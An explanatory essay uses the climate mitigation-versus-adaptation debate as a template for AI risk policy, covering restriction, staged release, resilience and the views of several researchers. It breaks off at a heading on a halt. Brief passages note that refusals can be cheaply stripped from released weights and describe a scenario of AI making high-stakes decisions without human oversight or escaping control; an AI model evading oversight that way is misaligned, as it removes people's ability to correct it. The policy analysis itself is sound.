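# Climate policy's mitigation-versus-adaptation debate as a template for AI risk policy

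## What mitigation and adaptation mean for climate and for AI

Climate policy reduces the harm from global warming through mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation limits warming by cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. Adaptation means changing buildings, farms and habits so that the warming that still occurs does less harm. For years many people in climate politics treated adaptation as a kind of surrender. Governments now pursue both, but disputes continue over how to divide money and attention between them. Researchers who study AI risk have come upon a similar choice. A government worried about a dangerous AI capability can try to keep companies from building or releasing it, or it can prepare society for many people having it.

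Most of the climate debate takes place within a few institutions. In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which aims to hold greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that avoids dangerous human interference with the climate. It has 198 parties, according to the secretariat's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The Paris Agreement of 2015, a treaty under the convention, aims to keep warming well below 2°C while trying for 1.5°C, and to make countries better able to cope with the effects. The United States left that agreement in January 2026 and is due to leave the convention itself in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The parties meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). The latest, in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November 2026 without an overall pact, and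 Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments also left undecided a proposed target of $120 billion for adaptation funding. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, assesses the published research, and its glossaries supply the standard definitions.

### A town by the sea

The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* defines mitigation as "a human intervention to reduce emissions or enhance the sinks of greenhouse gases". A sink is anything that removes a greenhouse gas from the atmosphere and stores it, such as a growing forest. A coastal town facing a rising sea benefits from mitigation, because the sea rises less in a cooler world. But the town can do very little mitigation alone, because its own emissions are a tiny share of the world total.

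The town can adapt on its own. The glossary defines adaptation as adjustment to actual or expected climate in order to moderate harm or exploit opportunities. For the town, this could mean building a sea wall, restoring wetlands, putting houses on stilts, halting construction on low ground, or moving inland in stages, all of which appear in an IPCC fact sheet on human settlements.

Residual damage is the harm that remains after mitigation and adaptation. Suppose, using invented figures, that floods would cost a coastal town $10 million a year by 2100 without either. Global emission cuts slow the rise in sea level and reduce the expected damage to $6 million a year. A sea wall then prevents $4 million of that, leaving $2 million a year in residual damage, which the town bears on top of the price of the wall. The value of the wall depends on how high the sea is after mitigation. For this reason,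 a careful definition of adaptation is reducing the harm caused by a given amount of warming.

Few coasts avoid all residual damage. Another IPCC fact sheet, on sea-level rise, lists only two measures that remove coastal risk for the coming decades: keeping new development away from the shore and relocating what is already there. The other measures delay the impacts or leave some risk. According to the IPCC's *Cities and Settlements by the Sea*, coastal flood risk could grow a hundredfold to a thousandfold by 2100 without effective adaptation and mitigation.

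Even here the terms are unsettled. If the whole town moves inland, it escapes the floods but gives up the place that the wall would have protected. In a note to a chart of coastal risks, the IPCC (2024) uses "response" rather than "adaptation" because retreat may or may not count as adaptation.

### The same division for AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply the distinction between mitigation and adaptation to AI. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability, where diffusion is the capability's spread from its first developer to many users and other developers. Society takes that level of diffusion as fixed, as the town does with warming, and deals with the consequences. The counterpart to mitigation is capability modification, which covers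 measures that change which capabilities exist or who gets access to them. Its strict form, capability restriction, means not building a capability or withholding it.

The paper itself makes the comparison with climate. Its first footnote likens capability modification to mitigation because both tackle a risk at its source. The footnote also cites an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of total climate finance, but the OECD publication behind it concerns the goal of raising $100 billion a year for developing countries, which is a much narrower category. The main text mentions climate only briefly. A companion post by one of the authors, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, discusses the analogy at greater length and gives flood defences and a change of crops as examples.

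The case for adaptation begins with the falling cost of training AI models. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing; two years later another firm, Mosaic, offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As the number of developers grows, supervising them all becomes harder and more intrusive. Modifying a model's capabilities to prevent misuse also hinders legitimate users: a model that refuses questions about virology frustrates students and vaccine researchers as well as terrorists.

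Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to the harm it causes into five steps to show where society can act. Capability modification acts on the first two steps, development and diffusion. Three kinds of adaptation, which they call avoidance, defence and remedy, act on the later steps. Their running example is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message tailored to one recipient.

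| Step | What happens | Type of measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a general-purpose model that can write convincing personal emails | Capability modification | The company leaves the capability out, or trains the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | The model reaches many users, among them a cybercriminal | Capability modification | The company widens access in stages, or cuts off customers who break its terms |
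| Use | The criminal automates emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Avoidance | The manufacturer makes staff names and addresses hard to find; the state threatens punishment |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets at sensitive files | Defence | Staff training, software that flags suspect emails, access for very few people and only with a colleague's approval |
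| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weak points, and people die | Remedy | False documents planted among the real ones; fewer incentives for staff with unwritten know-how to work for that state |

The paper classifies punishment as avoidance, even though a court sentences the criminal after the damage, because the threat of a sentence influences the decision to attack. The town can't use this kind of measure because threats don't affect the sea.

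The rows also depend on what the analyst chooses to worry about. In the companion post, the criminal wants money instead of weapon designs, so the remedy becomes insurance or compensation for the victims. Bernardi and colleagues recommend fixing one use, harm or impact first, then working out the other steps. They present the scheme as a way to think up measures and don't claim that the measures in their examples would work. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep spotting risks, choosing responses and checking the results.

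### Cases that are hard to sort

Most measures can be classified as mitigation or adaptation by where they act in the causal chain. This test is harder to apply to measures that act at two points at once, or at a point that neither definition covers.

Air conditioning is a form of adaptation because it makes hot days less dangerous without limiting warming. But where power stations burn coal or gas, more cooling means more emissions. The IPCC glossary's definition of maladaptation, which means protective measures that backfire, includes actions that increase climate risk by adding emissions. The same air conditioner can therefore be ordinary adaptation on a clean electricity grid but maladaptation on one powered by coal or gas. This challenges the assumption that warming stays fixed while people adapt to it.

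Carbon removal, whether by planting forests or by machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, meets the literal definition of mitigation because it enlarges sinks. Boucher, Forster and colleagues (2014), in *Rethinking climate engineering categorization*, doubted that the definition was meant to be read so literally. Negotiators included sinks in the convention to cover farming and forestry, and they probably did not have in mind the full range of later schemes, which includes fertilising the ocean with iron. The paper proposes separate categories for removal projects within a country's own territory and those that reach beyond it. This dispute is about whether mitigation is too broad a category to be useful, and it gives no reason to class carbon removal as adaptation.

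Solar geoengineering fits neither definition. It would reflect more sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025) points out, this does not reduce the amount of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, so it is not mitigation. It is not adaptation either, because its purpose is to make the climate less warm, not to adjust society to a warmer one. The glossary of the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* accordingly places it outside both categories. Solar geoengineering acts on the link between greenhouse gases and temperature, which neither category covers.

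Scale also separates adaptation from climate engineering. A town that paints its roofs white to cool its own streets is adapting, but brightening a whole region's surfaces enough to change the weather elsewhere would be climate engineering. Boucher and colleagues put the border where effects become measurable at a distance, and suggest about 30 by 30 kilometres as a typical local scale and 300 by 300 as a regional one. They admit that the line between the two is fuzzy.

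Staged release is the easiest of the AI cases to classify. A company opens a model to a few users and widens access step by step. This is capability modification because it changes who has the system and when. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend it as an aid to adaptation, because a slower release gives everyone else more time to prepare. Climate mitigation aids adaptation in the same way, since the town has longer to build its wall if the sea rises more slowly.

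Safeguards inside a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its output, also count as capability modification, though the label fits them less well. A refusal can leave the underlying ability intact, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can often remove the refusals cheaply. A filter blocks a particular use, which is what avoidance measures do. The paper classifies measures by where they are applied, so it places these safeguards upstream, because the developer acts on the model or on access to it.

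Watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-made, are hard to classify even under that rule. The developer inserts them, and the paper lists them with capability modification. But a watermark has no effect until a platform or a reader checks for it, and in the paper's example of election manipulation, detection tools and checks on where a piece of media came from count as defence. Watermarking therefore fits partly under each label.

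Rules that require a human decision-maker are adaptation, because the AI system keeps all its abilities and the rule binds the institution that uses it. It is less clear whether they are avoidance or defence. In the paper's scenario of gradual loss of control, institutions rely on AI more and more (the use) until AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, with no effective human oversight (the initial harm). A regulation that keeps AI out of certain government roles until it has proved trustworthy prevents the use, which is avoidance. A requirement that a human approve the decision, such as the one a 2023 US bill proposed for nuclear launches, allows the use but prevents the harm, which is defence. The paper also lists as a defence work to make AI systems act as people want even where nobody can supervise them. By the paper's definition, that seems to be in the wrong category,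 since it changes the AI system rather than the society around it.

The distinction between mitigation and adaptation therefore works in both fields, though imperfectly. But a shared vocabulary is weak evidence that lessons will transfer. In an appendix, Bernardi and colleagues worry that readers will take their paper as a call to play down capability modification. Many people in climate politics once had a similar fear about discussing adaptation. Climate researchers have since had decades to study that fear and the disputes that followed. Which of their findings should change what AI policymakers do?

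## Why climate adaptation was treated as defeatism, and how that changed

In the 1980s, people in climate policy discussions regarded adaptation as an important option, according to *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a 2007 commentary in *Nature* by Pielke, Prins and colleagues. A 1989 book mentioned in Resources' *Climate change policy imperatives* was titled *Greenhouse Warming: Abatement and Adaptation*, "abatement" being an older word for mitigation. Much of the early thinking was about nature more than people, though. Horstmann (2008), in *Framing adaptation to climate change*, connects it to a debate over how ecosystems adapt, largely by themselves.

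That debate influenced the 1992 convention. Article 2 calls for greenhouse gas concentrations to stabilise soon enough for ecosystems "to adapt naturally". Article 4 covers human adaptation. It obliges every party to plan for "adequate adaptation" and requires developed countries to help especially vulnerable developing ones with the cost. In *Coming full circle*, Roberts and Huq (2015) take these clauses as a sign that the drafters saw the need for adaptation from the beginning. But the convention does not define adaptation. Australia and New Zealand proposed a definition during the talks, and the other governments did not pursue it.

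Mitigation had the advantage that negotiators could quantify it. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 38 industrialised countries took on targets that would together have cut their emissions to 5.2% below 1990 levels. Adaptation had no equivalent targets, and for about fifteen years the talks were mostly about emissions. Richard Klein, a climate specialist at the Stockholm Environment Institute, said in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation* that people in those years thought adaptation meant giving up on mitigation, and that the subject was "politically incorrect".

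### What people had against it

The best-known attack on adaptation came from Al Gore, then a US senator, who called it a "kind of laziness" and an "arrogant faith" that people could react in time in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*. Larson's *The Adaptation Generation* quotes another passage, in which Gore worried that talk of adaptation would be a "soothing message of reassurance" and make delay more likely. Gore combines several complaints that need separate answers.

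Some of the hostility to adaptation was about how it sounded. The geographer Ian Burton noted in 1994 that the word "adaptation" suggested passivity and resignation, while "limitation", a term for emission cuts, suggested combat and control. Negotiators, scientists and activists feared looking like fatalists. Governments that doubted whether humans were warming the planet also disliked the subject, because planning for the effects of that warming meant admitting it would have effects.

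Other critics granted that adaptation was useful but thought it would come at the expense of mitigation. The Economist's *Adapt or die* (2008) reports that environmentalists used to compare it to putting out a fire on the Titanic, which was worth doing as long as somebody also changed course. Michael Thompson and Steve Rayner, two social scientists, likened the attitude to that of religious conservatives who dislike sex education because they see it as an ethical compromise that encourages the behaviour. In the negotiations, a country that raised adaptation risked looking undisciplined about its own emissions. This objection rests on a prediction about how people and governments behave, which psychologists tested in experiments only later.

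Adaptation also seemed to help polluters. In Grist's *Adaptation redux* (2006), the environmental writer David Roberts wrote that in the climate debate "advocating for adaptation means advocating for a non-response", and that he would not give cover to politicians who were protecting their corporate contributors. But rich countries, which had emitted the most, had their own reason to avoid the subject, because paying for protection against warming comes close to accepting liability for it. Horstmann reports that the United States resisted even the word "insurance" in a 2004 decision because the word tied extreme weather to climate change.

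Another objection was that adaptation was too local for a global treaty. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a cut anywhere helps everyone, whereas a sea wall helps one town. Roberts and Huq note that national governments carry out most mitigation, while local actors carry out most adaptation. Adaptation also depends on local forecasts, and *Adaptation to Global Warming* (2010) points out that climate models broadly agree on the planet's average temperature but much less on what will happen in any one place. Pielke and colleagues replied that cities, states and companies were taking on mitigation too, since so many national governments were failing at it. The objection about scale explains why nobody could write a single adaptation target, but it is a weak reason for leaving poor countries to pay for their own sea walls.

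### Inside the negotiations

Distaste among environmentalists was only part of the problem. Lisa Schipper's 2006 article *Conceptual History of Adaptation in the UNFCCC Process*, on which both Horstmann and Roberts and Huq rely, describes a tension between supporters of mitigation and supporters of adaptation throughout the discourse on climate policy. It also gives less emotional reasons for the neglect of adaptation. Governments believed that mitigation would prevent the impacts of climate change, and they could not say what adaptation would require because they did not know what form the impacts would take. The convention was also less explicit about adaptation than about mitigation, and every discussion of adaptation was implicitly an argument about liability as well.

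The confidence in mitigation had a precedent. Governments had recently agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the treaty worked. Greenhouse gases turned out to be harder to control because the science was more complicated and many more people would have to act.

National interests slowed work on adaptation further. Industrialised countries argued for waiting on the grounds that local forecasts were uncertain and countries risked adapting in the wrong way. Some large developing countries seem to have feared that donors would later expect commitments in return for adaptation money. Oil exporters had got their own losses from falling oil sales included in the same article of the convention as adaptation, and then made progress on adaptation conditional on progress on those losses. These positions would have kept adaptation near the bottom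 of the agenda even if no campaigner had called it defeatist.

### The case for adaptation

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado, had been objecting to this neglect since the 1990s. Pielke (1998), in *Rethinking the role of adaptation in climate policy*, pointed out an inconsistency in the IPCC's work. In 1996 the panel had called adaptation a "very powerful option" and a complement to mitigation, while conceding that hardly anyone had studied trade-offs between the two. He described the limits of mitigation and called for a larger role for adaptation. Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining "climate change"*, updated that critique and examined the logic of emission cuts step by step.

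Emission cuts protect people only if governments make them, the cuts slow warming, and slower warming reduces damage. Pielke doubted that governments would keep even their Kyoto promises. He cited Tom Wigley, a climate scientist who had used a climate model to compare full implementation of the Kyoto Protocol with business as usual and found that the treaty's effect on temperature would be undetectable for many decades. For damage, Pielke used the example of tropical cyclones, where losses under the IPCC's assumptions for 2050 were 22 to 60 times more sensitive to growth in population and wealth than to changes in the storms.

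The cyclone figure is less conclusive than it looks. The calculation varies one factor at a time, so it omits the extra damage a stronger storm does when more houses have been built on the coast. It also ends in 2050, before the slowest effects of warming arrive.

Pielke's most useful argument is a thought experiment he gave his students about a "Bright Sun World", where the climate changes exactly as it is changing now but the cause is a slightly stronger sun. In every class, someone said that such a world would need no climate policy because the change was natural. Someone else then pointed out that people on the coast would still want wind-resistant houses and hurricane insurance. Those measures are just as sensible when the cause is carbon dioxide, although the cause still matters for deciding whether to cut emissions and who should pay.

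The 2007 *Nature* commentary, which Pielke wrote with Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz, took the argument to a much larger audience. One of its reasons for giving up the "taboo" on adaptation was that any overhaul of the world's energy system would take decades to have a discernible effect on the climate, and past emissions had already made some change unavoidable. Even vigorous mitigation could do little to help people who would face floods in the next twenty years.

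This argument applies only partly to AI. Models whose weights anyone can download resemble past emissions, because later restrictions can't recall them. But a company can limit a new model's spread immediately by withholding it, while cuts in emissions take longer to have an effect.

The commentary's other main reason was that factors unrelated to emissions were increasing vulnerability. In the Philippines, officials had begun to worry about sea levels rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was causing the land to sink by several centimetres a year, and in places by more than ten. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, set off a debate about whether global warming was to blame, although scientists had expected such a disaster there for decades.

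Pielke and his co-authors also used malaria as an example, following Indur Goklany, a US government policy analyst. Goklany projected that the number of people at risk would double between 1990 and the 2080s, to 8.82 billion, even without climate change. Unchecked warming would add between 257 and 323 million. Stopping all further warming would therefore reduce the total by at most 3.5%, whereas bed nets, insecticide and better treatment could halve the annual death toll for $1.25 billion a year or less. Goklany compared that sum with a cost of about $280 billion for stabilising carbon dioxide, which is unfair to mitigation because it charges the entire cost of cutting emissions to a single disease. Even without that comparison, his figures strongly support fighting malaria directly, with measures such as bed nets, and give only weak support for cutting emissions.

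Critics thought the argument played down the threat. ThinkProgress' *Energy policy is NOT "perhaps largely irrelevant" to reducing climate impacts* denied that adaptation was a better or cheaper strategy than mitigation. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, told the *Los Angeles Times* that nobody can adapt to the melting of the Greenland ice sheet or to species extinction. Pielke (2008), in *LA Times on Adaptation*, accepted this as the best case for mitigation and said he had never proposed adaptation as a replacement. He concluded that emissions were a long-run problem and "meantime, we'll adapt". A reader, Jonathan Gilligan, replied that this could breed complacency. He agreed that adaptation was the only useful response to the hazards of the next fifty years, but said that protecting people in the following centuries meant starting deep emission cuts at once. Their remaining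 disagreement was mainly about how urgent those cuts were.

### From Marrakesh to Paris

Governments had begun to address adaptation before the *Nature* commentary appeared. The first Conference of the Parties dealt with adaptation funding in 1995, but the *Online Climate Change Consultation*, a statement from the UN's disaster reduction office (UNISDR), dates adaptation's wider prominence to the Marrakesh Accords of 2001.

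| Year | Step | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Marrakesh Accords | Set up a fund for the least developed countries, a Special Climate Change Fund and an Adaptation Fund under the Kyoto Protocol |
| 2005 | Nairobi Work Programme | Began five years of study and advice, covering natural swings in climate as well as human-caused change |
| 2007 | Bali Action Plan | Made adaptation a main topic of the talks on a successor to Kyoto, beside mitigation, technology and finance |
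| 2010 | Cancún Adaptation Framework | Created an Adaptation Committee and a process for national adaptation plans, in an agreement that gave adaptation the same priority as mitigation |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement, Article 7 | Set the Global Goal on Adaptation: to enhance adaptive capacity, strengthen resilience and reduce vulnerability |

Of these, Bali probably changed the most. *History and Politics of Climate Change Adaptation* (Singh and Bose, 2018), a paper for an organisation of developing countries, reports that negotiators lumped adaptation together with technology transfer and training until 2007, when it became a pillar of its own. The earlier Nairobi programme had no power to carry anything out, and developing countries complained that it would be of little use without pilot projects.

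Gore publicly changed his mind the year after Bali. "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention," he told The Economist in September 2008, adding that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. That is a good reason to adapt, but adaptation could still draw effort away from mitigation, which was his original worry.

The old objection persisted despite his support. Six months later, in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Monbiot (2009) argued against abandoning mitigation for adaptation. He thought stopping climate breakdown would cost far less than living with it, and told readers who considered emission cuts futile to look at how badly the world was doing at adapting.

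Article 7 gave adaptation formal standing in a treaty that nearly every country signed. It also kept the old link to mitigation by recognising that more mitigation can reduce the need for adaptation. Three years after Paris, Singh and Bose found developing countries struggling to get rules that would give adaptation parity with mitigation in practice. IIED's *Pocket guide to adaptation under the UNFCCC* adds that many of the concepts and measures still lacked clear definitions, which had also been a problem in 1992.

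### Why attitudes changed

Evidence that some warming was unavoidable is often given as the reason adaptation became accepted, but it only made the change possible and did not cause it. The IPCC's second assessment, published in 1996, already projected that temperatures would keep rising after 2100 even if greenhouse gas concentrations stabilised before then. Negotiators had this projection when they wrote the Kyoto Protocol, yet they gave adaptation little attention for another decade.

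Visible disasters seem to explain the growing interest in adaptation. The IPCC (2007) remarked that people may not take costly precautions against slow change without "some more dramatic stimulus". Klein attributed the interest to two decades of hurricanes, droughts and record temperatures. Palutikof, a climate researcher, argued in 2010, when drought ruined up to a third of Russia's grain, that the impacts no longer fell only on "the poor and the insignificant". Her examples date from that year, three years after Bali, so they can explain why interest lasted but not why it began. Hurricane Katrina, which struck in 2005, fits the timing better.

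*Adaptation and international climate policy* (Khan and Roberts, 2013) attributes the rise of adaptation since 2007 to the world's failure to agree on adequate limits to emissions. The dates fit this explanation. The United States had refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and by the IPCC's fourth assessment in 2007 it was clear that existing cuts would not prevent serious impacts. Roberts and Huq give a similar account, but add that past emissions would have made some adaptation necessary even if governments had pursued ambitious mitigation from the start.

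Developing countries had also been pushing for adaptation, and in 2002 they put forward the Delhi Declaration, which asked for more attention to it in the negotiations. Their pressure helps explain why the early steps taken at Marrakesh were funds rather than, say, building standards. But the pressure was uneven. The Economist noted that China, India and Brazil led most negotiations on behalf of developing countries, although their interests differed from those of very poor states and small islands.

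These causes came too close together to separate cleanly. In 2001 alone, the IPCC published its third assessment, the US government rejected Kyoto, and the Marrakesh conference set up its funds. Failed mitigation and pressure from poorer countries seem to explain the timing best, and unavoidable warming made both arguments hard to resist. None of these accounts includes evidence that the original fear was wrong. Governments took up adaptation because they had come to need it, without anyone first showing that it wouldn't harm mitigation.

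### Was it really a taboo?

The word comes largely from people who wanted more adaptation. Rayner, who made the comparison with sex education, co-wrote the 2007 commentary, and Pielke kept Gore's 1992 remarks in circulation. Besides Klein, Larson quotes an independent source, Michael MacCracken, who directed the US government's climate research programme from 1997 to 2001. He remembered that researchers brought up impacts and adaptation mainly to "scare people into mitigation", and that there was little research on how to adapt.

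Still, the taboo was not strict. The founding treaty included clauses on adaptation, a funding decision followed in 1995, and the IPCC endorsed adaptation in 1996. Economists discussed it openly. Wilcoxen and McKibbin (2004) wrote in *Climate Policy and Uncertainty* that any sensible response would include both mitigation and adaptation. Even David Roberts qualified his attack, which was on the order in which people raised the two subjects. In a companion post on Grist, he said that once the public firmly agreed on the need to cut emissions, it would be "crazy" not to prepare for changes already inevitable.

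Adaptation attracted less public debate than emissions did, perhaps partly because farmers can sow different seeds and families can move house without any international agreement. The Economist's *Facing consequences* (2010) gives this as one reason.

Writers have announced the end of the taboo more than once. A post on the blog Forest Policy Pub (2019) discussed an article reporting that once-derided ways of adapting were "gaining steam", and recalled that *Nature* had reported much the same in 2007. "Taboo" fairly describes how many campaigners felt, but "low priority" is closer to the record of the negotiations.

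### A cost of failure or ordinary development

After attitudes toward adaptation changed, people still disagreed about whether a government raising its flood banks was paying for damage caused by other countries' emissions or doing what any competent government on a flood plain would do anyway.

The convention leans towards the former view. It defines climate change as the change that humans cause by altering the atmosphere, on top of natural variation, whereas the IPCC's definition includes natural change. Under the convention's definition, adaptation is a cost that successful mitigation would have avoided. As Pielke showed in 2005, this led a 1996 IPCC report to count both costs and benefits for mitigation but only costs for adaptation, so the protection a stronger flood bank gives against ordinary floods was left out. It also led the Global Environment Facility, which managed money under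 the convention, to pay only for the share of a flood project that matched the additional harm from climate change. Poor countries had to calculate that share and then find someone else to finance the rest. At the 2004 conference in Buenos Aires, they complained that this made the money almost impossible to get.

Pielke wanted to separate adaptation from mitigation altogether and fund it as part of development, in New Orleans as much as in New Delhi. In a letter to The Economist, reprinted in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008), he welcomed Gore's reversal but warned that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as people saw it as a cost of failed mitigation. Saleemul Huq, a specialist in adaptation for poor countries, likewise told The Economist that most adaptation money should go to things countries were already doing, such as irrigation and drought-resistant seeds.

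David Roberts agreed with nearly all of this but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if better land use and help for the poor are worth having in any climate, they are responses to human suffering, not climate policy. Singh and Bose have a different reason to resist Pielke's proposal. They see adaptation money as a legal obligation of developed countries and part of a "climate debt". If adaptation is treated as ordinary development, those countries could count existing aid toward that debt.

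Much of the quarrel comes from using one definition to decide both what to build and who pays for it. An engineer has to design a flood bank for the whole flood, and the share of the water due to emissions matters only for dividing the cost. The convention's funders used the rule for dividing the cost to decide which projects could go ahead.

AI policymakers could repeat that mistake. In Bernardi and colleagues' example of AI-written phishing emails sent to an arms manufacturer, staff training and tighter access to files would also stop criminals who write their own messages. A fund that paid only for the AI-related part of the risk would first have to work out how large that part is, which would delay the manufacturer's training.

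## Who argues for restricting AI and who for adapting to it

The best-known case for adapting to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades and with people still in control.

Their main reason is that a new AI method changes little until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around those products. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around production lines first. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests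 but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

If AI spreads this slowly, society has time to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make resilience their main strategy against catastrophic risks, and they sort the possible measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets |
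| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers |
| Defences that help however AI develops | Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for defenders to use AI |
| Measures that help only if AI is a normal technology | Open release of models, more competition, several regulators instead of one |

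Narayanan and Kapoor call most of these "no regret" policies. The exception is the last row, whose measures, including open releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and staying ready to change course. But a government that was wrong to encourage open releases could not simply reverse the policy, because public weights can't be recalled. Open release also isn't adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it, since it increases diffusion instead of taking it as given.

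Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control for limiting how many people or states can obtain a capability. They think governments could not enforce it, because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also think it would make society more fragile. If thousands of applications depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

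Their remaining objection is political. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count estimates of AI catastrophe among these beliefs because forecasters have no record of similar events and no precise model to work from. Climate negotiators, by contrast, had physical models of the planet's average temperature.

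### Where the slow-diffusion argument stops

Slow diffusion gives little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Their case on misuse depends on whether a capability helps defenders more than attackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the fuzzer as a precedent. It is a program that finds software flaws by feeding in large amounts of malformed data. Fuzzers have long been freely available and far better than people at finding flaws on a large scale, yet they became mainly a tool of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. This is more reassuring for companies with security staff than for schools, hospitals and power grids, many of which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe as under-defended.

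For biological attacks, the 2025 essay argues instead that attackers need more than instructions, and that governments can control the other things they need by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, finds this unconvincing and considers biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. The reply also contends that the essay's predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

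By late 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were preparing for faster AI progress. With Bommasani, they announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of the effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They give the example of drug discovery, where AI may find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, so somebody has to work out how to speed up the trials safely.

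They also plan to test whether AI can automate AI research, the development that would most challenge their view. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended work, and they intend to repeat the trials with newer models. If the agents began to succeed, that alone would not refute the argument about slow institutions, since hospitals and courts would still take years to change, but they would have much less time to do it.

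### Toner's adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, favours adaptation even though she worries about attacks. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepted that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that somebody would try, and that society could not reliably stop them. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping such capabilities from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

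Toner objects that the cost of reproducing a given level of AI performance falls quickly, as it did with GPT-3, even though training the best model gets more expensive every year and few organisations can do it. This matters for terrorism because a model only has to be good enough to help a novice engineer smallpox, even if the best models are far ahead of it. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

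Toner therefore recommends using the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". During that time a government knows what attackers will soon be able to do. It can stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and help power companies rework their security. She objects to indefinite restrictions but supports limited ones that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before equivalents become openly available.

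Restriction and adaptation both depend on how quickly advanced AI capabilities spread. Toner wrote that a task needing a world-class computing cluster could often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most capable models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. The two figures measure different things, since a public model may still need expensive hardware, but a well-funded attacker can afford it. A restriction that holds for only a few months achieves little, and a power grid's security can't be rebuilt in that time.

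Toner admits that her strategy could fail for this reason, or because several threats arrive at once, or because a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking. She also excludes from it the risk that AI systems escape human control. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there because, she writes, people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves.

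### Resilience as a national advantage

Brian Jackson of RAND, a US policy research organisation, argues that resilience is in a country's own interest. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems because failures interact in ways nobody can foresee. Jackson expects such accidents when companies put AI agents into these systems. A country that develops advanced AI first could then fall behind one that loses less to accidents.

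In his illustration, the runner-up starts late but has accident costs 5% lower than the leader's, so it eventually overtakes the leader. How long this takes depends heavily on the size of those costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings each country $100 billion a year and the runner-up starts five years late. If accidents cost the leader $90 billion a year, the leader nets $10 billion a year and the runner-up $14.5 billion, so the runner-up's total passes the leader's about 16 years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader only $10 billion a year, that takes about 900 years.

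Jackson's argument is therefore strong only if accidents cancel out most of AI's benefits. He acknowledges that incidents so far have done fairly little damage, mostly to the organisations that caused them. He also assumes that the benefits are large and that the damage stops short of global catastrophe, which many supporters of restriction deny.

### The case for a halt

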